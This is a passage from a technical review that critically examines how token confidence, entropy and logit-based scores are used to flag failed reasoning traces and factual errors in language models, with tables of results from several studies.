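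Several methods turn the windows' confidence values into one score for the whole trace. The lowest-group score is the confidence of the least confident window. The bottom-10% score averages the least confident tenth of the windows, and tail confidence uses only the last 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues included tail confidence because the final steps matter most to the answer and because reasoning often gets worse towards the end of a long trace.

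They used these scores in two ways. In the offline version, the model finishes every trace, and only the most confident 10% or 90% take part in the vote. The online version saves computing by stopping low-confidence traces early. For each new problem, the model completes 16 warm-up traces, and the software records the lowest group score of each. The threshold is the level that the top 10% of these traces stayed above in the strict setting, or 90% in the lenient one. The software then stops any later trace as soon as its group confidence falls below the threshold.

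Setting the threshold from warm-up traces gives each problem its own baseline, so the traces for a hard problem don't all fall below the threshold just because confidence is low throughout. But only one or two of the 16 warm-up traces determine the strict threshold, far fewer than the ten observations beyond a threshold that Hyndman and Frazier recommend. This did little harm in practice, since using 8 or 32 warm-up traces instead usually changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

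The strict setting also rejects roughly nine traces in ten by design, whether or not anything has gone wrong with them, because it ranks traces against each other. A rejection shows only that a trace was less confident than the most confident traces sampled with it.

### How much the filter helped

Fu and colleagues tested five open models on four mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. They generated 4,096 complete traces for each problem, drew 512 of them for each vote, and averaged the results over 64 repetitions. The table gives the offline results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on three of the competitions.

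| Traces used | AIME 2025 | BRUMO25 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single trace | 91.8% | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Majority vote of 512 | 97.0% | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| Top 10% by tail confidence | 99.9% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| Top 10% by bottom-10% score | 98.1% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Top 10% by average over the whole trace | 97.9% | 85.7% | 80.3% |

The best-known result is 99.9% on AIME 2025, but that competition has only 30 problems, so the gain over majority voting is slightly less than one problem. The 64 repetitions reduce the luck involved in drawing traces from the pool, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few problems, because every repetition uses the same 30.

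Strict filtering also lowered accuracy in some cases. On BRUMO25, filtering by the bottom-10% score lowered it from 86.7% to 82.9%. On HMMT25, filtering by the average over the whole trace lowered it from 92.9% to 80.3%, or nearly four problems out of 30. This can only happen if a wrong answer wins the vote among the most confident traces but would have lost in the full set. Fu and colleagues attribute these losses to overconfidence and recommend keeping 90% of the traces where stability matters most. That is safer because it changes very little. With the lowest-group score, keeping 90% improved on majority voting by an average of 0.17 points over 20 combinations of model and competition. Keeping 10% improved on it by an average of 1.22 points, with gains in twelve combinations and losses in eight.

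The case for group confidence is that an average over the whole trace hides local failures. The results support this only weakly. Across 23 combinations of model and test set, and with the top 10% of traces kept each time, average accuracy was:

| Score used to choose traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 83.0% |
| First 10% of tokens | 81.9% |
| Whole trace | 83.9% |
| Weakest tenth of windows | 84.0% |
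| Weakest window of 512 tokens | 83.5% |
| Weakest window of 1,024 tokens | 84.0% |
| Weakest window of 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

The local scores beat the whole-trace average by about half a point at best, and the shortest window did worse than the whole trace. If single sharp drops ruined answers, short windows should have done better than long ones. Low confidence over a long stretch seems more informative than a brief dip, at least for choosing between traces of the same problem.

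The other well-known figure, a reduction of up to 84.7% in tokens, comes from the online version. GPT-OSS-120B reached 97.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 with that reduction, compared with 97.1% for majority voting. Stopping low-confidence traces accounts for only part of the reduction, because the online version also stops generating new traces once 95% of the weighted vote agrees on an answer. On AIME 2024, stopping low-confidence traces cut token use by 30% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and adding the agreement rule brought the reduction to 67%.

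### The worst point in a single trace

Group confidence needs other traces of the same problem for comparison. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for a signal that works on one trace alone. At each step they add the entropy H to a measure D of how far the next-token distribution has changed since the previous step. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions p and q with their average m:

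D = ½ Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / m(v)) + ½ Σ q(v) ln(q(v) / m(v))

D is zero if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have no token in common. The score of a trace, called instability strength, is the highest value of D + H at any step. Both terms were computed from the 50 most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, so that the method would also work on models whose providers return only a list of log-probabilities.

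In two models of about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the score picked out wrong answers with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.74 on the first 300 problems of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. In six models of up to 8 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.64 to 0.71 on all 1,319 test problems and 0.57 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, where answers require combining information from several passages. These AUCs are better than guessing, but too low to justify rejecting an individual answer.

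The traces were also short. Chen and colleagues capped the output at 128 new tokens in their main runs, so the results may not apply to traces a hundred times longer. The cap may also have caused some of the errors by cutting off solutions before their last line. This could explain why the Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved only 12% of the 300 problems but 43% of the full set.

On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the AUC was 0.05, which means right answers almost always had higher instability than wrong ones. The model got only 8 of 300 questions right, so the exact figure is unreliable. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors the model made with steady confidence.

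### What the divergence adds

D is meant to detect sudden changes in direction, but it is also high when nothing unusual is happening. When a model recites the alphabet, it gives "B" a probability close to 1, then "C", and so on. Each distribution puts almost all its probability on a token that had almost none one step earlier, so D is close to ln 2 at every step, even though the model is confident throughout. In ordinary text, too, the likely next word usually changes from one step to the next. D therefore comes close to ln 2 somewhere in almost every trace, so its maximum over a trace can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

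The ablations, in which Chen and colleagues removed parts of the signal, agree with this. For the Llama model on the 300 problems:

| Highest value in the trace of | AUC for wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Entropy plus divergence | 0.657 |
| Entropy alone | 0.650 |
| Change in entropy from one step to the next | 0.563 |
| Divergence alone | 0.511 |

Adding the divergence to entropy raised the AUC by 0.007. The 95% confidence interval for the combined score runs from 0.553 to 0.756, so a difference this small is no evidence that the divergence helps. Chen and colleagues suggest that D was nearly constant because they had only the top 50 tokens at each step. That may have contributed, but the alphabet example gives the same result with the full vocabulary.

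The order of the steps hardly mattered either. Shuffling the distributions within each trace and recomputing the score lowered the AUC only from 0.657 to 0.652. If the signal depended on the order of the steps, the AUC should have fallen more. For a version that used only the first 50 steps, shuffling lowered the AUC from 0.664 to 0.641, but some of that loss is expected because shuffling also changes which steps fall inside the window. The method is therefore best understood as a search for the highest entropy in the trace.

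### Early and late peaks

Chen and colleagues also examined when instability peaks. They grouped 100 traces from the same Llama model, this time recorded with the full vocabulary, by where the peak fell.

| Position of the peak | Number of traces | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the trace | 57 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

They call the early peaks corrective, because the model often went on to a right answer, and the late ones destructive. They argue that a model has time to recover if it goes wrong early, but not if it does so near the end. Their supporting theorem assumes that a model which returns to a good path too late will probably fail, which is nearly the same as the conclusion.

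Two of the 14 traces in the late group were right. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 2% to 43%, which extends almost to the figure for early peaks. Moving the boundaries between the groups didn't change the pattern, but this only regroups the same 100 traces.

A stricter check uses only the first 50 steps, so that the model has some time to recover even after the later peaks. Accuracy was 54% for the 13 traces that peaked in the first quarter of this window, 47% for the 34 in the second quarter and 28% for the 53 in the second half. These groups are more even in size, and the result is evidence against the explanation that traces with late peaks are less accurate only because the output is about to end.

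However, an early peak in uncertainty may not involve any recovery, because confidence is often low at the start of an answer. The peak will come early on problems that are easy for the model, since no later step is as uncertain as the opening words, while on hard problems some later step will probably be more uncertain. Early peaks would then go with right answers simply because they go with easy problems. Separating the two explanations would require comparing early and late peaks among several traces of the same problem.

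### Drops at points of choice

Some sharp drops occur because the next token determines how the reasoning will continue. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues (2024) call a token a forking token if replacing it with another leads to a very different set of final answers. To find these tokens, they had a model generate many continuations from each position in a text and compared the answers. A different token made little difference at most positions, but they found many forking tokens, including some at punctuation marks.

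Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, so it can't show whether a position is a fork, where the choice of token changes the outcome. After "I enjoy eating", entropy is high, but the choice of food won't change the answer to a mathematics problem. At another position, entropy may be low even though a token with a probability of 2% might send the solution in the wrong direction. A single forward pass gives the entropy, but finding a fork requires generating many complete continuations.

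In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that only a minority of tokens in a reasoning trace have high entropy, or low confidence, and that these tend to determine which line of reasoning follows. They then trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but updated the weights using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This worked about as well as training on all tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, and better for larger models. Training on only the other 80% gave markedly worse results. A monitor that treats every high-entropy token as a fault would therefore flag many of the positions where useful reasoning takes place.

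*THINKROUTER* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a choice matters at these positions. The paper works with a method called Soft Thinking. At each reasoning step, the software averages the numerical representations of the most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the result back into the model instead of committing to one token. This preserves several possibilities, but it can blend incompatible directions, such as multiplying and dividing.

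THINKROUTER uses the average only when the likeliest token has a probability above a threshold. Below the threshold, the sampler draws a single token as usual. Xu and colleagues selected a threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 for each model and dataset, using ten problems that they then left out of the test. With Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they found:

| Method | Right answers |
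|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 59.0% |
| Soft Thinking throughout | 62.9% |
| Random switching between the two | 66.0% |
| Single token at low confidence, average otherwise | 74.8% |

Random switching is the important comparison because it shows how much of the gain comes from mixing the two methods in any proportion. Choosing the positions by confidence added nearly nine points over random switching. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On the coding tests, the difference was under one point in either direction for three of the four models. Each year's AIME scores are based on only 20 problems, so one problem is worth five points.

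Xu and colleagues found that the positions below the threshold were mostly transitions such as "but" and "alternatively", words that start an action, such as "let" and "verify", and task-specific symbols, such as mathematical notation and units. Fu and colleagues also noticed low confidence at similar words, including "wait" and "however", but regarded repeated occurrences as a sign that the reasoning was breaking down. Both observations can be correct, because a single "however" may introduce a useful check, whereas a long stretch full of them suggests that the model keeps switching between lines of reasoning. Group confidence responds mainly to the second case, because one low position barely changes the average.

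The relation between confidence and correctness can also reverse. Under Soft Thinking, Xu and colleagues found that traces leading to wrong answers mostly had fewer low-confidence steps than traces leading to right ones. They hypothesize that blending incompatible options adds noise, which builds up until the model becomes confident in a poorly supported direction. The result doesn't contradict the findings of Fu and colleagues, because Soft Thinking gives the model blended inputs that it never sees in ordinary generation. But anyone using low confidence as a warning has to check, for each way of running the model, whether it is associated with wrong answers or right ones.

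Another harmless drop occurs at the end of the trace. Reasoning models produce a special token to mark the end of their thinking, and Xu and colleagues examined the ten steps before it. The probability of the most likely token typically fell sharply there or was already low. This makes sense if the model could either finish or make another check at that point. They also argue that lower confidence makes the model finish sooner, which would explain why their method shortened the traces. The timing is consistent with this claim but doesn't establish that low confidence caused the model to stop.

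A monitor that scores individual tokens would have to make an exception for these closing steps, but tail confidence doesn't need one because it is an average over 2,048 tokens. Even if all ten positions were as flat as position B, they would lower an average of 17 by only 0.06.

### Whether to continue at low confidence

If a model is still uncertain after thousands of tokens, more reasoning could solve the problem or be wasted. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) studies this by measuring confidence in the answer instead of in each token of the trace. Whenever the model writes "Wait", which often introduces a check of earlier work, the software immediately prompts it for a final answer. Confidence is the average probability of the tokens in that answer.

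When Qwen3-4B worked on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, traces that led to right answers usually reached high confidence early and took about 12,000 tokens on average. Those that led to wrong answers took more than 25,000, and their confidence tended to go up and down. High confidence usually meant the model had settled on an answer, but low confidence was ambiguous because a model that is exploring may still find the right solution.

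Their method, CoDE-Stop, ends the reasoning when confidence is high or when it has been unstable for too long. The confidence needed to stop is 0.90 at first and rises to 0.95 within two steps. For instability, the method checks at each step i whether

2c(i) − c(i−1) < 0.55

where c is the confidence in the interim answer. The left side is the value that confidence would reach at the next step if it kept changing at the same rate. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 0.4, which counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.7, which does not. Each unstable step adds a weight to a running total, which Hosseini and colleagues call the degeneration score, and the reasoning ends when the total reaches a limit. The weight is ln(T/t) + 1, where t is the token position of that step and T is the current length of the trace. After 10,000 tokens, an unstable step at token 1,000 therefore counts 3.3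 times as much as one that has just occurred.

They gave early steps more weight because confidence separated right and wrong traces best near the start. Later, it rose even in traces that led to wrong answers. Fu and colleagues found that confidence in the first 10% of tokens was of no use, but they measured confidence in the tokens of the trace itself, not in interim answers. Early in a trace, the model is restating the problem and planning, and its confidence in those words has little to do with the answer. An interim answer directly tests whether the model can already solve the problem.

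The studies also made different comparisons. Fu and colleagues ranked traces of the same problem against each other, so difficulty was constant. Hosseini and colleagues averaged over right and wrong traces from many problems, and the wrong ones would have come more often from the hard problems. Some of the early separation may therefore reflect differences between problems, which would be little help in telling whether a particular trace has gone wrong. The AUCs of Chen and colleagues have the same limitation.

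The effect of stopping can be seen by comparing CoDE-Stop with DEER, an earlier method that stops only when confidence in the interim answer is high. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy and average length of reasoning were:

| Test set | Full reasoning | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 76.0% (15,137 tokens) | 71.3% (11,086) | 68.3% (10,368) |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.2% (8,447) | 56.0% (3,763) | 54.2% (3,085) |
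| MATH500 | 95.3% (4,878) | 94.8% (2,808) | 94.0% (2,671) |
| GSM8K | 96.7% (1,668) | 96.4% (763) | 95.8% (708) |

On GPQA Diamond, DEER lost more than nine points, although it interrupted the model only when confidence in the interim answer was high. Some of those answers were wrong, and the model would have corrected them if it had continued. High confidence mid-trace is therefore an unreliable sign of a correct answer on hard science questions, even if it works well on school-level mathematics.

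CoDE-Stop lost a further 1.8 points there and 3.0 on AIME. These losses give only a rough estimate of how much accuracy drops when a method gives up on unstable traces, because the two methods also use different thresholds for high confidence. Averaged over the four test sets, CoDE-Stop lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 5.2 points across the four models in the study and cut total tokens by 19% to 43%. Hosseini and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to that of strong baselines, which is fair for the model that lost 1.5 points but overstates the result for the one that lost 5.2.

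Much of the degeneration score's benefit comes from trace length, because a longer trace has more steps that can be unstable and add to the total. When Hosseini and colleagues removed this effect by rescaling the weights to sum to one, the saving in tokens almost disappeared. They also found that adding a fixed limit of 40 steps to DEER, with no measure of instability, removed some of the wasted reasoning. CoDE-Stop still did better at the same accuracy, and the traces with high scores included some that looped or kept switching between answers, so changes in confidence add some information beyond the number of steps.

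## Drops in factual answers, and factual errors without one

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked Meta's Llama 2 to name a president. The most likely first token of the name was "Barack", with a probability of only 0.377. The model had learned the names of many presidents, and Abraham Lincoln would have been just as correct. When they asked about the future of the universe, the model gave a very high probability to a single hypothesis, although physicists haven't settled the question. Judged by confidence alone, the correct answer about presidents looks less reliable than the answer about cosmology.

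When a user asks a model to name a U.S. president, the model's uncertainty about which one to name is aleatoric because many answers are right, and further training should not remove it. If the user instead asks who was president in 1840, and the model spreads its probability over the same names, the uncertainty is epistemic because only Martin Van Buren is right.

### Why one distribution cannot separate the two

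Take a simpler case in which the model gives "Barack" and "Abraham" a probability of 0.5 each. Let θ stand for whatever fact the model may be missing, and p(v | θ) for the distribution it would give if it had that fact. The next-token distribution is then an average over the possible values of θ, and its entropy splits into two parts:

H(p) = Σ P(θ) H(p(· | θ)) + I

The sum is the aleatoric part, the entropy that would remain on average after the model had learned the fact. The other term, I, is the epistemic part, the entropy that the fact would remove. (Statisticians call it mutual information.)

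| | Either name is right | Only one name is right, and the model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token distribution | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Aleatoric part | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.69 nats |

The softmax output contains only p, so it gives only the total. Any score computed from p will be the same in both columns. Drawing more tokens doesn't help either, since it only improves the estimate of p.

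Ordinary training produces low probabilities for right answers. As Ma and colleagues point out, every training text that continues with "Barack" raises that token's probability and lowers those of all others, including "Abraham". The loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so the more right answers a question has, the less probability each one gets.

### Grouping answers by meaning

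Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, removes one harmless source of spread, differences in wording. The model answers the same question several times, often ten. A second, smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. The method computes entropy over these groups instead of over tokens or word sequences.

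Suppose ten samples name Paris as the capital of France in ten different phrasings. Their entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if each phrasing counts as a separate answer, and zero if answers with the same meaning are grouped together.

The method doesn't solve the problem of the presidents, though. If four samples name Obama, four name Lincoln and two name Washington, the semantic entropy is 1.05 nats. It is the same if the samples are split the same way among three proteins, only one of which is the target of a drug. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero. Ma and colleagues raise both objections, and add that the score can't be used to assess a single response because it describes a set of samples.

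### Reading logits as evidence

Their own method starts from the fact that the softmax function keeps only the differences between logits. They imagine one question that occurred three times in the training data, with three different answers, and another that occurred 3,000 times, with three kinds of answer. The probabilities could be the same for both, but they expect the logits to be larger for the second question. They treat each token's logit as the amount of evidence the model has accumulated for that token.

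The method takes the K largest logits at a position, α₁ to α_K, and uses them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. With parameters of 2, 2 and 2, many different splits between three answers are plausible. With 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000, the probabilities are almost certainly close to a third each. Writing α₀ for the sum of the K logits, the two uncertainties are:

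aleatoric = −Σ (α_k / α₀) (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))

epistemic = K / Σ (α_k + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The aleatoric score is the average entropy of distributions drawn from the Dirichlet. The epistemic score falls as the logits grow.

In a medical answer from Llama 2, a comma had high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, which is consistent with a position where many other tokens would also have fit. Both uncertainties were high when the model recommended chromium for diabetes. When it repeated the name of a supplement from earlier in the answer, aleatoric uncertainty was low but epistemic uncertainty was high. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a case where the model can predict what comes next but lacks knowledge of the subject. They define a token's reliability as 1 / (aleatoric × epistemic), so it is very low only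 when both uncertainties are high.

The difficulty is that adding a constant to every logit changes these scores but not the model's predictions. Ma and colleagues give the logits 20 and 18, and 30 and 28, as pairs with the same softmax probabilities. Putting both through their formulas gives:

| | Logits 20 and 18 | Logits 30 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Entropy | 0.37 nats | 0.37 nats |
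| Aleatoric score | 0.68 nats | 0.68 nats |
| Epistemic score | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Reliability | 29 | 44 |

The reliability rises by about half with no change in what the model predicts. The aleatoric score is also oddly high, close to the two-token maximum of 0.69. This is because the formula treats 20 and 18 as shares of 53% and 47%, while the model gives one token a probability of 0.88.

The constant can differ between contexts. In the last step of a typical language model, each token's logit is the product of a row of weights and a vector h, the network's internal state at that position. Adding the same vector w to every row changes all the logits at that position by w·h. The altered model would have the same training loss and write the same answers as the original, but someone could choose w to raise or lower the epistemic score in particular contexts.

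Ma and colleagues accept that shifting all the logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, but argue that training still constrains the logits. They split the training loss into a term from evidential learning, a method designed to produce this kind of evidence score, and a remainder that limits the size of the logits. The argument still fails because the two terms add up to the ordinary loss, so a shift that raises one lowers the other by the same amount.

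They also offer a theorem that the sum of the K largest logits grows during training. In the proof, a training step of size η raises the correct token's logit by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and lowers every other token's logit by η times that token's own probability. These changes sum to zero over the whole vocabulary. If the correct token is among the K largest, their sum rises by η times the total probability of the tokens outside that group. When the group already has 99.9% of the probability, the rise is a thousandth of η. If the correct token is outside the group, the sum falls. The proof also assumes that training adjusts logits directly, whereas real training adjusts weights that all contexts share.

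Still, the zero sum suggests what the size of a logit could mean. If the average logit stays near zero throughout training, a large logit is one that is far above the average of the vocabulary. That height doesn't depend on any added constant:

u(v) − average of u = ln p(v) − average of ln p

The right-hand side contains only probabilities, so the softmax preserves the meaningful part of a logit's size, which measures how improbable the rest of the vocabulary is under the model. This may well be related to knowledge, for example if long training on familiar contexts pushes irrelevant tokens further down. Computing it doesn't require the logits, but it does require the full next-token distribution rather than just the top 20 log-probabilities.

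### Does the evidence score work anyway?

A score can be useful even if the theory behind it is weak. Ma and colleagues tested theirs on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, with six Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They graded the answers in two ways, by an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers and by asking a Llama 3 model. The average AUCs for separating right answers from wrong ones were:

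| Score | Graded by similarity | Graded by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Token entropy | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Logit evidence | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The evidence score performed better than plain entropy under both kinds of grading, but its lead shrank from 5.5 points to 2.8. Some of the lead also depends on how the token scores are combined. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with answers graded by similarity, the lead was 7.3 points when each method averaged the 25 least reliable tokens, but only 0.3 points when each averaged all tokens.

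Another of their experiments is closer to the question about presidents. The models labelled the emotions in tweets, where more than one label could be right, and a rule decided whether to add a second label. Adding one only when the epistemic score was low beat the best competing rule for all six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 points. This is better evidence that the score contains something that entropy doesn't, though it isn't evidence that the logits' absolute size is the reason. One could test that by subtracting the average logit at each position and checking whether the advantage remains.

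Ma and colleagues also note that most commercial services don't return the logits the method needs, and that it doesn't suit distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's probabilities.

### Asking a larger model

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) compared a small model's distribution with that of a much larger model, which they used as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model has an entropy of 2 nats at some position and the larger one has 0.1 given the same text, more knowledge evidently removes most of the uncertainty, so they treat that uncertainty as epistemic. If both have about 2 nats, it is more likely that the text could continue in several ways.

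Running a larger model alongside a small one removes the compute savings of using the small one, so Ahdritz and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the small model's internal activations where the larger model would be confident. The probes were accurate, and those trained on one kind of text also worked on others. The small model's activations therefore contain some information about the type of uncertainty that is missing from its entropy.

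The comparison depends on the quality of the larger model. If both models lack an obscure fact, the missing knowledge will look like a question with several answers. If the larger model is confident where it shouldn't be, a question that does have several answers will look like a gap in the smaller model's knowledge.

### When a flat distribution is the right answer

Chance events are a clean test of that kind of overconfidence because the correct distribution is known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a card. Each task had a plain version and one that asked for a fair or uniformly random choice. The researchers sampled five answers per version and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

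Both models answered "heads" every time. The probability of "heads" rounded to 1.0 in the plain version and was still above 0.99 when the prompt specified a fair coin. For the die roll, GPT-4.1 gave "4" an average probability of 0.924, compared with 0.167 for a fair die. The entropy was about 0.31 nats, compared with 1.79 for a fair die (converted from bits). For a random card, the DeepSeek model picked the seven of hearts with a probability of 0.994.

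All the answers were valid, and both models could describe the right odds in conversation. Lovering and colleagues (2025), whom Toney-Wails and Wails cite, found a similar mismatch when the prompt stated the odds. In one problem, a marble was drawn from 17 red and 99 blue marbles, so a correct distribution would give "blue" a probability of 0.85 and have an entropy of 0.42 nats.

In these tasks, the anomaly is that confidence doesn't drop when it should. A monitor that looks for low confidence would not flag a model that always calls heads, and would raise more alarms if the model improved by dividing its probability more evenly. The results also suggest caution in using a larger model for comparison. Compared with GPT-4.1, a smaller model that divided its probability evenly between heads and tails would appear to lack knowledge that GPT-4.1 has.

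In the plain version of the die roll, the DeepSeek model answered "4" all five times, although it gave its chosen tokens an average probability of only about 0.3. That would happen in well under 1% of cases if the sampler drew from the recorded distribution, so the recorded probabilities may not match the sampler, as the earlier warning described. A lower temperature in the provider's software could explain the mismatch, but five samples and a short list of tokens are too little to rule out other explanations.

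### How well a drop finds a wrong answer

Quiz questions mostly avoid the problem of several right answers. There is usually one correct name, and the model commits itself to it in the first token or two. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured confidence at just that point. They let the model answer once with greedy decoding, skipped any opening words such as "Answer:", and took the 100 likeliest tokens at the first position with content. After rescaling these to sum to one, they computed:

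φ = 1 − H / ln 100

This score is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. A model that gives two names a probability of 0.5 each still scores 0.85, so the score isn't the probability that the answer is right.

They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions, with no documents to consult. For comparison, they also sampled ten more answers per question, grouped them by meaning and recorded what share agreed with the greedy answer. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a number. The average AUCs over the three models were:

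| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning between samples | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.705 | 0.695 |

The difference between first-token confidence and agreement in meaning was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and test set, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that first-token confidence, which needs one generation instead of eleven, matches sampling. Combining the two scores raised the AUC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests they mostly detect the same uncertainty.

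A larger model gave a similar result on TriviaQA. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 7,227 of the dataset's questions. The model answered 75.5% correctly, and the log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.76.

First-token confidence averages an AUC of 0.82 overall, which still leaves many errors undetected. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of the right answers would catch only about 36% of the wrong ones.

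### Wrong names in longer answers

In a long answer, the monitor also has to find which part is wrong. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built a test for this, called HalluEntity, from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as a date, a place name or a single function word. They used GPT-4o to label the units, based on an earlier data set that marked individual facts as true or false, and then corrected the labels by hand. About 15% of the units were wrong. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, only the place was wrong.

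They then had 17 other models score the biographies. With Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| Score | AUC | Share of errors flagged | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 74% | 18% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 86% | 17% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 66% | 38% |

The last two columns use the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms for each score. Overall, 15% of units were wrong, and those flagged by surprisal or entropy were wrong only slightly more often.

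One reason drops in confidence miss factual errors is that the two tend to occur in different parts of a sentence. Yeh and colleagues found that surprisal was higher early in a sentence and lower towards the end, but only 9% of the first six words were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. A sentence can open in many ways, while its end often has to supply a specific club, year or town, and the preceding words may make a false one seem plausible.

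Focus, a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects for this. It scores only keywords, such as names and nouns. It adjusts the probabilities for how common each word is, then adds surprisal to a measure based on entropy. Finally, it raises a word's score if the model's attention links it to earlier words with high scores. In one biography, this last step helped to flag a false statement about the football club Shakhtar Donetsk, because an earlier reference to a "Ukrainian club" already had a high score.

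Some of the improvement probably comes from ignoring function words. The labelling treats neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, so a score that sets them to zero will gain AUC without distinguishing true names from false ones any better. Focus still raised many false alarms among named entities. In one passage, it marked "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" as doubtful, though both were correct.

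ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but other models supplied the probabilities, which is another difference from the quiz studies. A high surprisal therefore meant that Llama 3 gave the word a low probability, not that ChatGPT had. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have worked better. Using a larger substitute made little difference in most cases. These results show that a substitute's drops mark errors in long answers poorly, but they don't establish how well a model's own drops do.

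An alternative to measuring confidence is to check the text's claims. *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.797 on HalluEntity for a pipeline that uses GPT-OSS-120B to extract factual statements for verification, and 0.776 for simply prompting GPT-5.2 to find the errors. Both AUCs are close to that of Focus. The pipeline did better on average precision, which puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.40 for Focus in the study by Yeh and colleagues. This comparison is approximate because the two studies may differ in their set-ups.

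### Errors without a drop

Some undetected errors fall just above the threshold, but others come with as much confidence as right answers, and no threshold can separate those. In an idealised case where every wrong answer either had an obvious drop or was indistinguishable from a right answer, an AUC of 0.76 would mean that 48% of the errors had no drop. Real scores overlap more gradually, but the example shows that an AUC well above 0.5 is compatible with many confident errors.

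Misleading text in the prompt can cause factual errors without a drop in confidence. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 3,000 questions from two data sets that pair each question with a relevant passage. They had another model rewrite the passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one.

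With the false passage, the models often gave consistently wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions that the models answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage and less than 40% of the time with the false one. Using the same logit-based formulas as Ma and colleagues, they found that epistemic uncertainty stayed low even though the answers had changed from right to wrong. Their figures describe the most confident tokens in each response, so the models may have been less certain about other tokens. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given a passage in which "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election. It then named him as president, with higher logits than when it had answered without a passage.

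A name can get a large logit because it has just appeared in the model's input, which is a serious problem for the idea that large logits indicate knowledge. The model may still be working as intended, since a system that answers from supplied documents is meant to rely on them. A confidence alarm can't detect whether those documents are true.

An alarm based on drops can therefore help decide which answers to check first, but the absence of an alarm isn't evidence that an answer is correct. Gabriel and Wang recommend using low first-token confidence to trigger a search, a refusal or human review, and say they don't expect their score to catch confident falsehoods. Raising the threshold to catch them would flag more and more right answers before it reached the errors with the highest confidence.

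### What probes of activations add

The network computes a great deal that doesn't appear in the next-token distribution. A linear probe takes the activations at one layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. If this simple calculation separates two kinds of cases, the activations contain information about the difference.

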